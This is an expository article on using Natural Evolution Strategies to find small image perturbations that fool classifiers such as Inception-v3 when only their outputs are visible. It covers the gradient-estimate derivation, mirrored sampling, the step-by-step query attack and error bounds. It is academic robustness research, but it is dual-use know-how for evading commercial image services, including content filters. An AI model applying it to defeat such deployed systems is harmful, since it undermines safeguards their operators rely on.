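# Natural Evolution Strategies for finding small image changes that fool a classifier

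## Small image changes, and attackers who see only the classifier's outputs

Natural Evolution Strategies (NES) is a technique for optimising a function when only its outputs, not its derivatives, are available. Researchers have used it to attack image classifiers since late 2017. An attacker who can only submit images and see the classifier's outputs can use NES to find a small change that makes the classifier mislabel an image.

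An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers. Inception-v3, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, accepts pictures 299 pixels wide and 299 pixels high, with red, green and blue values for each pixel. Each picture is therefore a list of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers. This count is the input dimension, d, and the picture is a point x in d-dimensional space. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales each number to run from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (full intensity), and most later work does the same.

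The classifier is a function that maps the d numbers to one probability per class. The probabilities add up to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used a photograph of a bagel as a test case, for which Inception-v3 returned 97.0% for "bagel", 1.15% for "guillotine", 0.07% for "pretzel" and 0.0006% for "grand piano".

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. To find one, an attacker needs a single number that measures whether a change to the picture helps. The usual choice is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to some class. For the bagel picture, the loss on "bagel" is about 0.03 and the loss on "grand piano" is about 12. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do, so the attacker pushes up the loss on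 the true class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong class in advance and pushes down the loss on that class. Targeted attacks are harder, and much harder with 1,000 classes, because the classifier must choose one particular wrong class rather than any of 999.

### How small is small

"Slightly" needs a measure. Suppose a picture had only three numbers and an attacker changed them by 0.03, 0 and −0.04. Three measures are in common use, and they give three different answers:

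- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 0.04.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of entries that changed at all, here 2. (For colour pictures Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel with a new red and a new blue value counts once.)

Most of the NES experiments use ℓ∞ with a perturbation bound ε of 0.05. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this bound lets every value change by up to 0.05 × 255 = 12.75, or about 13 levels. It doesn't limit how many values change. If all 268,203 of them shift by the full 0.05, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 25.9, so the size of a bound in one norm means little in another. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly. With full access to Inception-v3, they could make it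 misclassify pictures by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one level in 255, which is far less than 0.05 allows.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why such small changes are enough. Much of what a neural network computes is weighted sums of its inputs. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the contributions add up, and the sum grows by ε × m × d, where m is the average size of a weight and d is the number of inputs. With ε = 0.05, m = 0.001 and d = 268,203, the sum grows by about 13.4. The attacker has to know the right direction, because random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large, a random pattern of +0.05 and −0.05 typically moves the sum by only ε × m × √d, or about 0.026, which is some 500 times less.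 Consistent with this, when Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) added Gaussian noise to 100 ImageNet pictures in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, none of their five networks ever returned the chosen target class.

### Following the gradient

The direction comes from the gradient, a list of d slopes. Each slope measures how fast the loss rises as one number in the picture increases. Someone who has the network's weights can compute all d slopes in one backward pass (backpropagation).

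Under an ℓ∞ bound, the best step uses only the signs of the slopes in the gradient and ignores their sizes. For a small change δ, the loss changes by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d, where the g's are the slopes. The bound limits each δ separately, so a large change to one pixel doesn't reduce how far another can move. Each term is therefore largest when its δ goes the full distance in the direction of its slope. For example, with slopes of 3, −0.1 and 0.5 and a bound of 0.05, moving by 0.05, −0.05 and 0.05 raises the loss by 0.18. Moving in proportion to the slopes, with the largest move set to 0.05, raises it by only 0.154. An ℓ2 bound limits the combined size of the changes across all pixels, so the best step is the gradient itself, rescaled to the permitted length.

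Goodfellow and colleagues took one such step of size ε and called it the fast gradient sign method. One step trusts the slopes at the starting point across the whole distance, though, and in a real network the slopes change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. For a targeted attack on class t, one round is

x ← clip( x − η · sign(gradient of the loss on t) ),

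where η is the step size and "clip" pulls every value back to within ε of the original picture and to between 0 and 1. If a pixel began at 0.40 and ε is 0.05, it may wander between 0.35 and 0.45; a step that would take it to 0.458 leaves it at 0.45. An untargeted attack puts a plus in place of the minus and uses the loss on the true class.

PGD's reputation rests largely on *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The team ran PGD from many random starting points on two collections of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects in ten classes). The loss climbed steadily and levelled off after a few steps. Even over 100,000 restarts on a single picture, the final losses clustered tightly. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that a much better, isolated solution could exist, but gradient methods did not find one.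 An attacker with a usable gradient therefore has most of what the attack requires.

### What an attacker can see

Everything so far assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the classifier's weights. Owners of commercial classifiers seldom release the weights, so an attacker usually has to rely on queries, submitting one image at a time and reading the output. Services differ in how much their outputs reveal. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) distinguished these cases in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, and most later work on NES follows their distinctions.

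With full scores, every query returns the probabilities of all the classes, so the attacker can compute the loss exactly and see how even the smallest change to the image affects it.

With top-k scores, the service returns scores for only the k highest-ranking classes. Google Cloud Vision worked this way in 2018, and its "confidence scores" did not sum to 1. An untargeted attack can still track the score of the true class, but a targeted attack may have no score to track, because the target class may rank below the top k. In the bagel example, the fifth-highest probability was 0.01%, so a service that returned five scores would not have returned one for "grand piano".

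In the label-only setting, the attacker sees no scores, just the predicted label or a ranked list of labels, like the tags in Google Photos. A small change to the image usually leaves this output unchanged, so the slope measured between the two outputs is zero.

Some attackers never query the target. They build the adversarial example on their own network and hope it also fools the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses this zero-query condition to separate transfer attacks from attacks that adapt to the target's outputs.

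The number of queries is a natural measure for attacks that query the classifier, because services charge by the query and often limit the rate, while computing time depends on the attacker's hardware. Ilyas and colleagues cite a Clarifai service for detecting explicit images that charged $2.40 or more per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so a million queries cost about $2,400. An attacker therefore works within a query budget, the maximum number of queries allowed for one image.

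### Measuring the slopes one pixel at a time

An attacker who sees the classifier's full scores can estimate the missing gradient by two-sided finite differences. The attacker raises one value in the picture by a tiny amount h and queries the classifier, then lowers the original value by h and queries again. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2h, approximates the slope of the loss for that value. The attacker repeats this for every value in the picture. The method is accurate, with an error that shrinks as h².

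It also needs a very large number of queries. Inception-v3 has 268,203 input values, so one gradient takes 2 × 268,203 = 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues report that a single evaluation takes tens of milliseconds on one graphics processor. Even at 10 milliseconds, one gradient takes about an hour and a half, and at the Clarifai price it would cost nearly $1,300. PGD needs a new gradient for every step. Another version raises each value and compares the result only with that for the unchanged picture. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) counts 268,204 queries for this version, about half as many, but the number still grows in proportion to the number of values in the picture.

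Chen and colleagues built ZOO (for "zeroth order optimization") to get round this. The attack picks 128 values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, and updates those values before picking again, without first measuring the complete gradient. This is called coordinate descent. To shrink the search on large pictures, the attack works on a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which it enlarges to full size before adding it to the picture.

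On 150 ImageNet pictures, with a cap of 1,500 rounds, ZOO produced an untargeted misclassification of Inception-v3 in 88.9% of cases. A white-box attack succeeded in 100%, with an average ℓ2 change about a third as large. The cap equals 384,000 queries per picture, which is fewer than it takes to estimate one full gradient at the original resolution. The coarse pattern contributed much to this result, because it has only 3,072 numbers, and 384,000 queries would be enough to estimate its complete gradient 62 times.

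Targeted attacks on Inception-v3 remained difficult. Chen and colleagues tried to make the network classify a picture of a bagel, on which the untargeted attack had failed, as a grand piano. They started with the coarse pattern, refined it twice and concentrated the queries on the pixels that seemed to matter most. The attack first succeeded at round 15,227, after some 3.9 million queries, and the full run of 20,000 rounds took more than four hours. Without the gradual refinement, the attack failed. A single picture chosen for its difficulty can't give an average, but it shows how many queries and how much time a targeted attack could take in 2017. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2019) later cut ZOO's mean query count by at least 93% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

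### Attacking a copy instead

The main alternative in 2017 was to attack a substitute network, which avoided measuring the target's gradient. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes how an attacker generates synthetic pictures, queries the target for their labels and trains the substitute on the results. Because the attacker owns the substitute, they can compute its gradients and run any white-box attack on it. They then use the resulting adversarial examples against the real target.

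Using a substitute model often works for untargeted attacks, but in 2017 it mostly failed when the attacker wanted a chosen class. Chen and colleagues compared substitute attacks with their own method, ZOO, on small images. The better of two substitute attacks reached the chosen class in 26.7% of attempts on MNIST and 11.5% on CIFAR-10, against roughly 97% to 99% for ZOO. They trained the substitute from only 150 starting images, so a more determined attacker might have done better. However, they also gave the substitute the same architecture as the target, an advantage that a real attacker could not count on.

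Liu and colleagues provide better evidence, because they had no competing query attack to promote and worked with full-sized ImageNet networks. They built adversarial examples on one of five networks and tried them on the other four. Between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples fooled the new network, but targeted examples produced the chosen class in only 0% to 4% of cases, even though the allowed changes were fairly large. The root-mean-square change was about 23 grey levels, whereas a bound of ε = 0.05 would have kept the change to every value under 13.

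Geometry may explain why untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks for the same picture are almost at right angles, so the best direction on the substitute is almost useless for predicting the best direction on the target network. But the borders of the region where each network gives the correct answer line up fairly well. An untargeted attack only needs to cross that border somewhere, while a targeted attack has to land in one particular region out of a thousand.

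In the same study, Liu and colleagues partly remedied this by building each example on four networks at once. A fifth network then returned the chosen class in 11% to 46% of cases, though the changes were about 30 grey levels. Targeted transfer is thus unreliable but not hopeless. Transfer rates still vary widely, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) puts them anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two networks and the data. Researchers are still actively studying transfer, as the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) shows, and they now test targeted transfer routinely. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) does so at ε = 16/255, a slightly looser limit than 0.05, and cautions that a convenient choice of substitute can make transfer look better than it is.

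In December 2017, an attacker who wanted a particular wrong answer from an ImageNet classifier could make millions of queries or use a copy of the classifier to find an image that might also fool the original. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, called the existing methods "either unreliable or query-inefficient" and proposed using NES, which tests the classifier by adding random noise to all the pixels at once.

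## How NES estimates a gradient from outputs

NES was originally a general-purpose optimiser. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, used it to maximise functions that they could evaluate at any point but could not differentiate. They built on evolution strategies, a family of methods that Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced in the 1960s and 1970s. An evolution strategy evaluates a batch of candidate solutions, keeps the best, changes them slightly at random and evaluates again. NES keeps a probability distribution, called the search distribution, instead of a set of candidates. It draws each batch from this distribution, then shifts it so that the next batch will do better on average.

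In an attack on a classifier, the candidates are noisy copies of one picture. Let F(x) be the quantity the attacker tries to increase by changing the picture x. For a targeted attack on class t, F is the logarithm of the probability of t, which is the negative of the loss on t. For an untargeted attack, F is the loss on the true class. Each query gives one value of F.

### Averaging over noisy copies

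Take a picture x and add independent Gaussian noise to each of its d numbers. The noisy copy is z = x + σu, where u is a list of d random draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ is the noise scale. NES does not try to raise F(x) directly. It tries to raise the average of F over all possible noisy copies,

J(x) = E[ F(x + σu) ],

where E means the average over the random draws of u. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, describe this average as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original function.

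Raising the average J is a sensible substitute for raising F itself. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so a higher J guarantees that some picture has an F at least that high. *Stochastic Variational Optimization* (Bird, Kunze and Barber, 2018) builds its account of NES on this inequality. Averaging also smooths out jumps in F. In the label-only setting, F is 1 for the target label and 0 for any other, but the share of noisy copies that get the target label changes gradually as the picture moves, provided σ is large enough for some copies to cross the border between labels.

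The main attraction of J, though, is that an attacker can estimate its gradient from values of F alone. Write π(z | x) for the probability density of the noisy copy z when the picture is x, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to x. The derivation takes five lines:

- ∇J(x) = ∇ ∫ F(z) π(z | x) dz. This writes the average as an integral over every possible noisy copy.
- = ∫ F(z) ∇π(z | x) dz. Moving the picture changes how likely each copy z is, but it doesn't change the classifier's output for that copy, so the gradient applies only to π.
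- = ∫ F(z) [∇π(z | x) / π(z | x)] π(z | x) dz. This multiplies and divides by the same number.
- = ∫ F(z) ∇log π(z | x) π(z | x) dz. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the function divided by the function.
- = E[ F(z) ∇log π(z | x) ]. An integral weighted by π is an average over draws from π.

The derivation ends with the gradient of log π, the log-density of the noise, so the attacker doesn't need to differentiate the classifier. The attacker chose the noise distribution and can work out this gradient by hand. Wierstra and colleagues call this the log-likelihood trick. It works for any search distribution whose log-density has a known derivative, and they also develop versions with heavy-tailed distributions such as the Cauchy.

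For Gaussian noise the derivative is very simple. The log-density is a constant minus ‖z − x‖² / (2σ²), where ‖z − x‖ is the straight-line distance between the copy and the picture. Its gradient with respect to x is (z − x)/σ². Since z − x = σu, this equals u/σ, and therefore

∇J(x) = (1/σ) E[ F(x + σu) u ].

An attacker can't average over every possible u, but can draw n of them and average those:

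ĝ = (1/(nσ)) × the sum of F(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ over i = 1, …, n.

NES weights each noise vector by the value of F it produced. Noise that raised F counts for more than noise that lowered it, so over many draws the sum tends towards changes that raise F. Every query tests all the pixels at once. The estimate ĝ is of the gradient of the blurred function J. Bird and colleagues show that the gap between this gradient and the gradient of F shrinks in proportion to σ².

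### Why the noise comes in mirrored pairs

With a small σ, this plain estimate is nearly useless. Suppose the attacker wants the bagel picture from earlier to come out as "grand piano". F(x) is then about −12. Close to x, F is almost a straight slope:

F(x + σu) ≈ F(x) + σ(g·u),

where g is the true gradient and g·u is the sum of each slope times the noise on its pixel. Multiplying by u/σ, as the estimate requires, gives F(x)u/σ + (g·u)u.

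The term (g·u)u holds the useful information. Its first entry is g₁u₁² + g₂u₁u₂ + g₃u₁u₃ + …. On average u₁² is 1 and each product of two different draws is 0, so the entry averages g₁. Every other entry likewise averages the matching entry of g.

The term F(x)u/σ does not depend on the slopes. It averages to zero because each entry of u is negative as often as positive, but it can be very large in a single draw. With F(x) = −12 and σ = 0.001, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 12,000 to every entry. Averaging over 50 queries reduces this only to about 1,700. Bird and colleagues put the term's contribution to the variance at F²/σ² per query, which grows without limit as σ shrinks.

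The remedy is to query each noise vector twice, once added and once subtracted. The copy x − σu has the noise vector −u, so it contributes −F(x)u/σ + (g·u)u. Adding the two contributions cancels the constant term exactly and keeps the useful one. The average of the pair is

[ F(x + σu) − F(x − σu) ] / (2σ) × u.

With n queries, the attacker has n/2 such pairs, and the full estimate is

ĝ = (1/(nσ)) × the sum of [ F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ over i = 1, …, n/2.

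Statisticians call the technique antithetic sampling. Salimans and colleagues credit it to Geweke (1988) and note that researchers on evolution strategies call it mirrored sampling, after Brockhoff and colleagues (2010).

Even with mirroring, some noise remains because u is random, so (g·u)u varies from draw to draw however small σ is. Bird and colleagues claim that both bias and variance fall to zero as σ does, but their own formula leaves a variance that depends on the slopes and the number of pairs.

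Subtracting a fixed number from every output would also deal with the constant. Sun, Schaul and colleagues (2009), in *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies*, show that this leaves the average of the estimate unchanged, whatever the number, while altering its variance. The obvious number to subtract is F(x), the output for the unchanged picture, and it gives

[ F(x + σu) − F(x) ] / σ × u.

This one-sided version needs one query for F(x) and one for each noise vector, so the same number of queries covers almost twice as many directions. But it doesn't cancel curvature that is equal on both sides of x. In a mirrored pair, that curvature changes both outputs by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes it. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) describes an extreme case, a point where the true gradient is zero and a single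 mirrored pair returns exactly zero, while the one-sided estimate almost never does.

In practice, using either version matters more than which one is used. Bird and colleagues found that the two performed much alike. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024) reports experiments in which mirroring generally did worse than other ways of reducing variance. Attacks on classifiers have still mostly used mirrored pairs.

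The pairs also connect NES with the finite differences of the previous section, because the fraction in front of u is a two-sided finite difference along a random direction instead of along one pixel. In December 2017, Ilyas and colleagues used this to rewrite the estimate as an average of (g·u)u over the sampled directions. If an attacker replaced the random vectors with d vectors that each change a different pixel by one unit, these terms would sum to the complete gradient. NES uses only a few dozen directions, each involving every pixel, so its estimate is incomplete.

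### An example with two pixels

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, the true gradient is (3, −1), F(x) is −12 and σ is 0.001. The attacker knows F(x) and σ but not the gradient.

The attacker draws u = (1, 0.5) and queries the mirrored pair. The outputs are −11.9975 and −12.0025. Their difference is 0.005, and dividing by 2σ = 0.002 gives a slope of 2.5, which matches 3 × 1 − 1 × 0.5. Multiplying this slope by u gives an estimate of (2.5, 1.25).

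The sign for the second pixel is wrong because one pair can't separate the effects of two pixels. The noise raised both pixels and F went up, so both entries are positive, even though raising the second pixel by itself lowers F.

Now the attacker draws u = (−0.5, 1). The outputs are −12.0025 and −11.9975, the slope is −2.5, and the contribution is (1.25, −2.5). The average of the two contributions is (1.875, −0.625), and both components have the correct sign.

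Without mirroring, the plain formula uses only the two queries that add noise and gives roughly (−2,998, −9,001). This estimate is useless because the constant −12, divided by 0.001, is far larger than the slopes.

NES is more accurate in this example than it would be in a real attack. The average (1.875, −0.625) is exactly 0.625 times the true gradient because the two noise vectors are equally long and at right angles, and because there are as many vectors as pixels. An attacker who uses 50 queries to estimate the gradient for an Inception-v3 image has only 25 directions for 268,203 values. Many of the estimated signs will therefore be wrong, and the attack has to make progress despite them.

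If some signs in the estimate are wrong, a step based on signs can raise F by less than it should, or even lower it. If the attacker had stopped after the pair along (1, 0.5) and raised both pixels by 0.01, F would have gone up by 0.02 instead of the 0.04 that the right signs would have given. A pair along (0.1, 1) gives a slope of −0.7 and an estimate of (−0.07, −0.7). A small move in proportion to those numbers raises F, as it does for any single pair whose slope isn't zero. But if the attacker uses only the signs and lowers both pixels by 0.01, F falls by 0.02, because the first pixel affects F more and its small, wrong entry now counts as much as the second pixel's.

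### What was "natural" about it

The word "natural" refers to a part of the original method that attacks on classifiers leave out. Wierstra and colleagues adjust both the centre of the search distribution and its covariance, which sets how wide the noise is in each direction and how the noise on different inputs is correlated. The search can then take large steps at first, widen the noise along a promising direction, and narrow it near the optimum.

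Following the ordinary gradient of J works badly here because the size of an update varies as 1/σ. A typical draw lies about σ from the centre, and the log-derivative divides that distance by σ². Updates are therefore tiny when σ is large. As the search reduces σ to locate an optimum precisely, they become huge and move the centre far away. Wierstra and colleagues demonstrated this on a very simple problem, minimising z² in one dimension. Across 1,000 runs with a low learning rate, the median run failed to settle on the minimum.

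NES measures each update by how much it changes the search distribution, rather than by how far it moves the parameters. Suppose the centre of a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ moves by 0.01. If σ is 0.1, the old and new distributions overlap almost completely, and their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is 0.005. If σ is 0.001, the centre has moved by ten standard deviations, the distributions hardly overlap, and the divergence is 50.

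The natural gradient is the direction that raises J fastest for a given small divergence. To compute it, the algorithm multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix,

M = E[ ∇log π (∇log π)ᵀ ],

which records how sensitive the distribution is to each parameter and to each pair of parameters together. This is still how the full method works. *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes the same multiplication by the inverse Fisher matrix. CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy that adapts its covariance, also turns out to follow a natural gradient, as *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) explains.

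Very little of this survives when the noise is fixed and equal in all directions. The only parameters left are the d numbers of the picture at the centre. The log-derivative is u/σ, so

M = E[ u uᵀ ] / σ² = I/σ²,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Sun and colleagues had already derived the general result, in which the part of the Fisher matrix for the centre is the inverse of the covariance. The inverse of I/σ² is σ²I, so the natural gradient is σ² times the ordinary gradient. It has the same direction and a different length.

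Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, also note that Ilyas and colleagues did not use the natural gradient in their attack on classifiers, and that using it would only have changed the step size. With σ = 0.001, the natural and ordinary gradients differ in length by a factor of a million. This makes no difference to an attack that keeps only the signs of the entries, because multiplying every entry by the same positive number does not change the signs.

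Adapting the covariance is impractical for a full-sized image in any case. For 268,203 inputs, a full covariance matrix has about 36 billion separate entries, too many for an attacker to learn from 50 queries at a time. Wierstra and colleagues offer a version for high dimensions that adapts only one width per input, but the attacker would still have to learn 268,203 widths.

Wierstra and colleagues held that search gradients were workable only with the natural gradient. The attack does well without it because the problem they identified comes from narrowing the noise, which the attack never does. Mirrored pairs also help, because the difference between the two outputs shrinks along with σ, so dividing by σ no longer makes the result very large. Taking the sign of the estimate then fixes how far each pixel moves. The attacker also doesn't need to find an exact optimum, since any image within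 the bound that gets the wanted label will do.

Salimans and colleagues introduced this simplified form of NES in March 2017 to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. In their work, x was the list of a network's weights and F was the total reward from one episode. They sampled Gaussian noise in mirrored pairs, with the same fixed σ for every weight because they had seen no benefit from adapting it. Following Wierstra and colleagues, they also replaced the raw values of F with their ranks so that a few extreme results couldn't dominate the sum.

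They also pointed out that the estimator already had other names, including "simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation" and "zero-order gradient estimation". So in the literature on attacks, "NES" means finite differences along random Gaussian directions, and the method uses almost nothing from the natural gradient or evolution.

### The attack, step by step

In December 2017, Ilyas, Engstrom, Athalye and Lin used this estimate in PGD instead of the true gradient. They presented a revised version of the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2018.

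Published accounts count samples differently, which can obscure a factor of two in the number of queries. In the text of the ICML version, Ilyas and colleagues use n for the number of noisy copies and draw n/2 noise vectors. Their pseudocode draws n noise vectors and queries each one twice, so it makes 2n queries and divides by 2nσ. Their reported population of 50 therefore means 50 queries per step according to the text and 100 according to the pseudocode. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) has the same ambiguity. It describes 20 "query samples" per step but allows for 20 pairs and one further query, or 41 queries in all. Below, n is always the number of queries.

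The pseudocode in the ICML version estimates the gradient of the target class's probability, but the update formula subtracts the sign of the estimate. Following both literally would lower the target's probability. Because the attacker wants to raise F, the correct step adds the sign, whereas subtracting it is correct when the gradient is of a loss that the attacker wants to lower.

A targeted attack on class t starts with x equal to the original picture, x₀. The attacker chooses σ, n, the step size η, the perturbation bound ε and a query budget, and then repeats five steps:

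1. Estimate the gradient. Draw n/2 noise vectors, submit x + σu and x − σu for each of them, and compute ĝ from the n outputs with the mirrored formula.
2. Take the sign of every entry of ĝ, which leaves a list of +1s and −1s.
3. Move the picture: x ← x + η · sign(ĝ).
4. Clip every value of x back to within ε of its value in x₀, and to between 0 and 1.
5. Submit the new x. Stop if the classifier returns t or if the budget has run out. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

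An untargeted attack stops when the classifier gives any wrong label. The bound applies only to the image the attacker keeps. The noisy copies in step 1 may slightly exceed it because they are used only to estimate the gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.05 on ImageNet pictures. With n = 50, each round takes 51 queries, including the test at the end. A pixel that moves in the same direction every round reaches the edge of its range after five rounds, and later rounds can still bring it back. The 536,406 queries needed for one pixel-by-pixel gradient would be enough for more than 10,000 rounds. Within a round, none of the n queries for the estimate depends on another's result, so an attacker can send them all at once if the service allows it. Salimans and colleagues used the same property to spread their training over as many as 1,440 parallel workers.

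Ilyas and colleagues used the logarithm of the target's probability as F in 2017, while their 2018 pseudocode uses the probability itself. The gradient of log P is the gradient of P divided by P, and P is positive, so for small σ the two choices give gradient estimates with nearly the same signs. Both versions multiply the noise by raw outputs, without the ranking that Salimans and colleagues used.

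Both versions also mention momentum, which mixes each new estimate with a running average of earlier ones before the step. Each round changes each pixel value by at most η, so successive gradients are often similar. The running average can combine information from several rounds without further queries, but the older estimates may be out of date.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, use the same estimator with mirrored pairs, and the same signed step and clipping. They apply the noise to an image generator's internal representation instead of to the pixels, so that the altered picture still looks natural. Their F is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class, which they update at every query so that an untargeted attack can switch whenever another wrong class becomes more likely.

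## Theory: noise scale, samples and the error of one estimate

An NES estimate misses the true gradient for two reasons. It estimates the gradient of the blurred function J, which differs slightly from the true gradient, and this fixed error is the bias. It also averages only a few dozen random directions, so it varies from one set of draws to the next, and this scatter is the sampling variance. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021) derived limits on both for mirrored pairs in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*. Their work was motivated by reinforcement learning and simulation, but the estimator is the same one used to attack classifiers.

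### Bias and the best noise scale

Berahas and colleagues allow for slightly wrong scores. The attacker wants the gradient g of a smooth function φ, but each query returns F, which may differ from φ by up to ε_f. Rounding can cause this difference, since a service that gives scores to two decimal places can be off by 0.005. Kinks in the loss can cause it too. Inception-v3 consists largely of units whose output bends sharply at zero, so its loss isn't smooth, and φ is then a smooth function within ε_f of that loss. The analysis also uses a number M that limits how fast the curvature of φ changes. If the picture moves a distance r, the second derivative of φ in any direction changes by at most M × r.

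With these definitions, the distance between the gradient of J and g is at most

dMσ² + √d · ε_f/σ.

The term with M is the bias caused by blurring. Noise of size σ on each of d values puts a noisy copy at a straight-line distance of about σ√d from the picture. For Inception-v3 and σ = 0.001, that distance is 0.52, or about 520 times σ. Squaring the distance and multiplying by M gives dMσ². Constant curvature adds nothing to the bias because it cancels out, as it does in a mirrored pair.

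The part with ε_f grows as σ shrinks. The estimate divides differences in F by σ, which magnifies any error in the scores.

A large σ therefore blurs the loss, and a small σ drowns the signal in score error. The bound is smallest where its derivative with respect to σ is zero, which is where 2dMσ = √d · ε_f/σ². Solving for σ gives

σ = ( ε_f / (2√d · M) )^(1/3).

For example, ε_f = 10⁻⁶, M = 1 and d = 268,203 give σ ≈ 0.00099. This is almost exactly the 0.001 used in the 2018 ImageNet attacks, but the match is a coincidence because M = 1 is an arbitrary choice. Because of the cube root, a guess for M that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 makes σ wrong by only a factor of 10, so a rough guess is enough. If the service rounds its scores to two decimals, ε_f rises from 10⁻⁶ to 0.005, and the best σ rises about 17-fold.

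The bound covers the worst case, in which the score errors line up with the noise. Rounding errors usually don't, so they mostly add variance instead of bias. A simpler check is whether the two outputs of a mirrored pair differ by more than the error in the scores. In the earlier example, the network's 268,203 slopes all have size 0.001, so its gradient has length 0.001 × √268,203 ≈ 0.52. With σ = 0.001, the outputs of a pair typically differ by 2σ × 0.52, or about 0.001. Scores with six decimals would show this difference clearly. With two decimals, both copies would get the same score in more than nine pairs out of ten, and those pairs would contribute nothing to the estimate.

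### What more samples can and can't reduce

Write k for the number of mirrored pairs, so k = n/2, and ‖g‖ for the length of the true gradient. Berahas and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate along any direction is at most

(3/k) × [ 3‖g‖² + M²σ⁴(d+2)(d+4)(d+6)/36 + ε_f²/σ² ].

Inside the brackets, 3‖g‖² comes from the random choice of directions, the term with M from changing curvature, and the term with ε_f from errors in the scores. Using more pairs reduces all three, because 1/k multiplies the whole bracket. It doesn't reduce the bias, which doesn't depend on k, so if σ is badly chosen, the estimate would still be wrong even with a million pairs, though it would vary very little.

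The term 3‖g‖² is the noise that remains however small σ is. Berahas and colleagues saw its effect in a test with a 20-dimensional function and 80 random directions per estimate. When the function values were exact, changing σ made no visible difference to the random-direction estimates, whereas finite differences along the coordinates became steadily more accurate as σ fell.

The same analysis shows how much mirroring helps. For the one-sided estimate, the curvature term in the brackets is L²σ²(d+2)(d+4)/4, where L is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes. The score-error term is four times as large as it is with mirroring.

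### How well the estimate points

If the scores are exact and σ is small enough to ignore curvature, the estimate ĝ is the average of (g·u)u over k random directions, and only the random choice of directions causes error. An attack that keeps only the signs of ĝ doesn't use its length, so the natural measure of quality is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between ĝ and g. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

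The cosine is ĝ·g divided by the two lengths, and each piece has a known average:

- The average of ĝ is g, so the average of ĝ·g is ‖g‖².
- The average of ‖ĝ − g‖² is (d+1)‖g‖²/k, an exact result that Berahas and colleagues derive for a function with constant slope.
- Adding ‖g‖² gives the average squared length of ĝ, which is ‖g‖²(k+d+1)/k.
- Dividing ‖g‖² by ‖g‖ and by the square root of that squared length gives

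cosine ≈ √( k / (k + d + 1) ).

This replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, which makes the result about 1% too high at 25 pairs. Nothing about the network appears in it except the number of inputs. For Inception-v3 it gives:

| Mirrored pairs (k) | Queries | Cosine similarity | Typical error, as a multiple of ‖g‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 0.0097 | 104 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.019 | 52 |
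| 2,709 | 5,418 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 268,203 | 536,406 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 1,072,816 | 2,145,632 | 0.89 | 0.5 |

With 25 pairs, the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 89.4 degrees. Doubling the cosine of this angle takes four times as many queries, as long as k is much smaller than d. Random directions are a poor way to get an accurate gradient. With 536,406 queries, two-sided differences along each pixel would give a cosine of almost exactly 1, while NES would reach only 0.71 with the same number.

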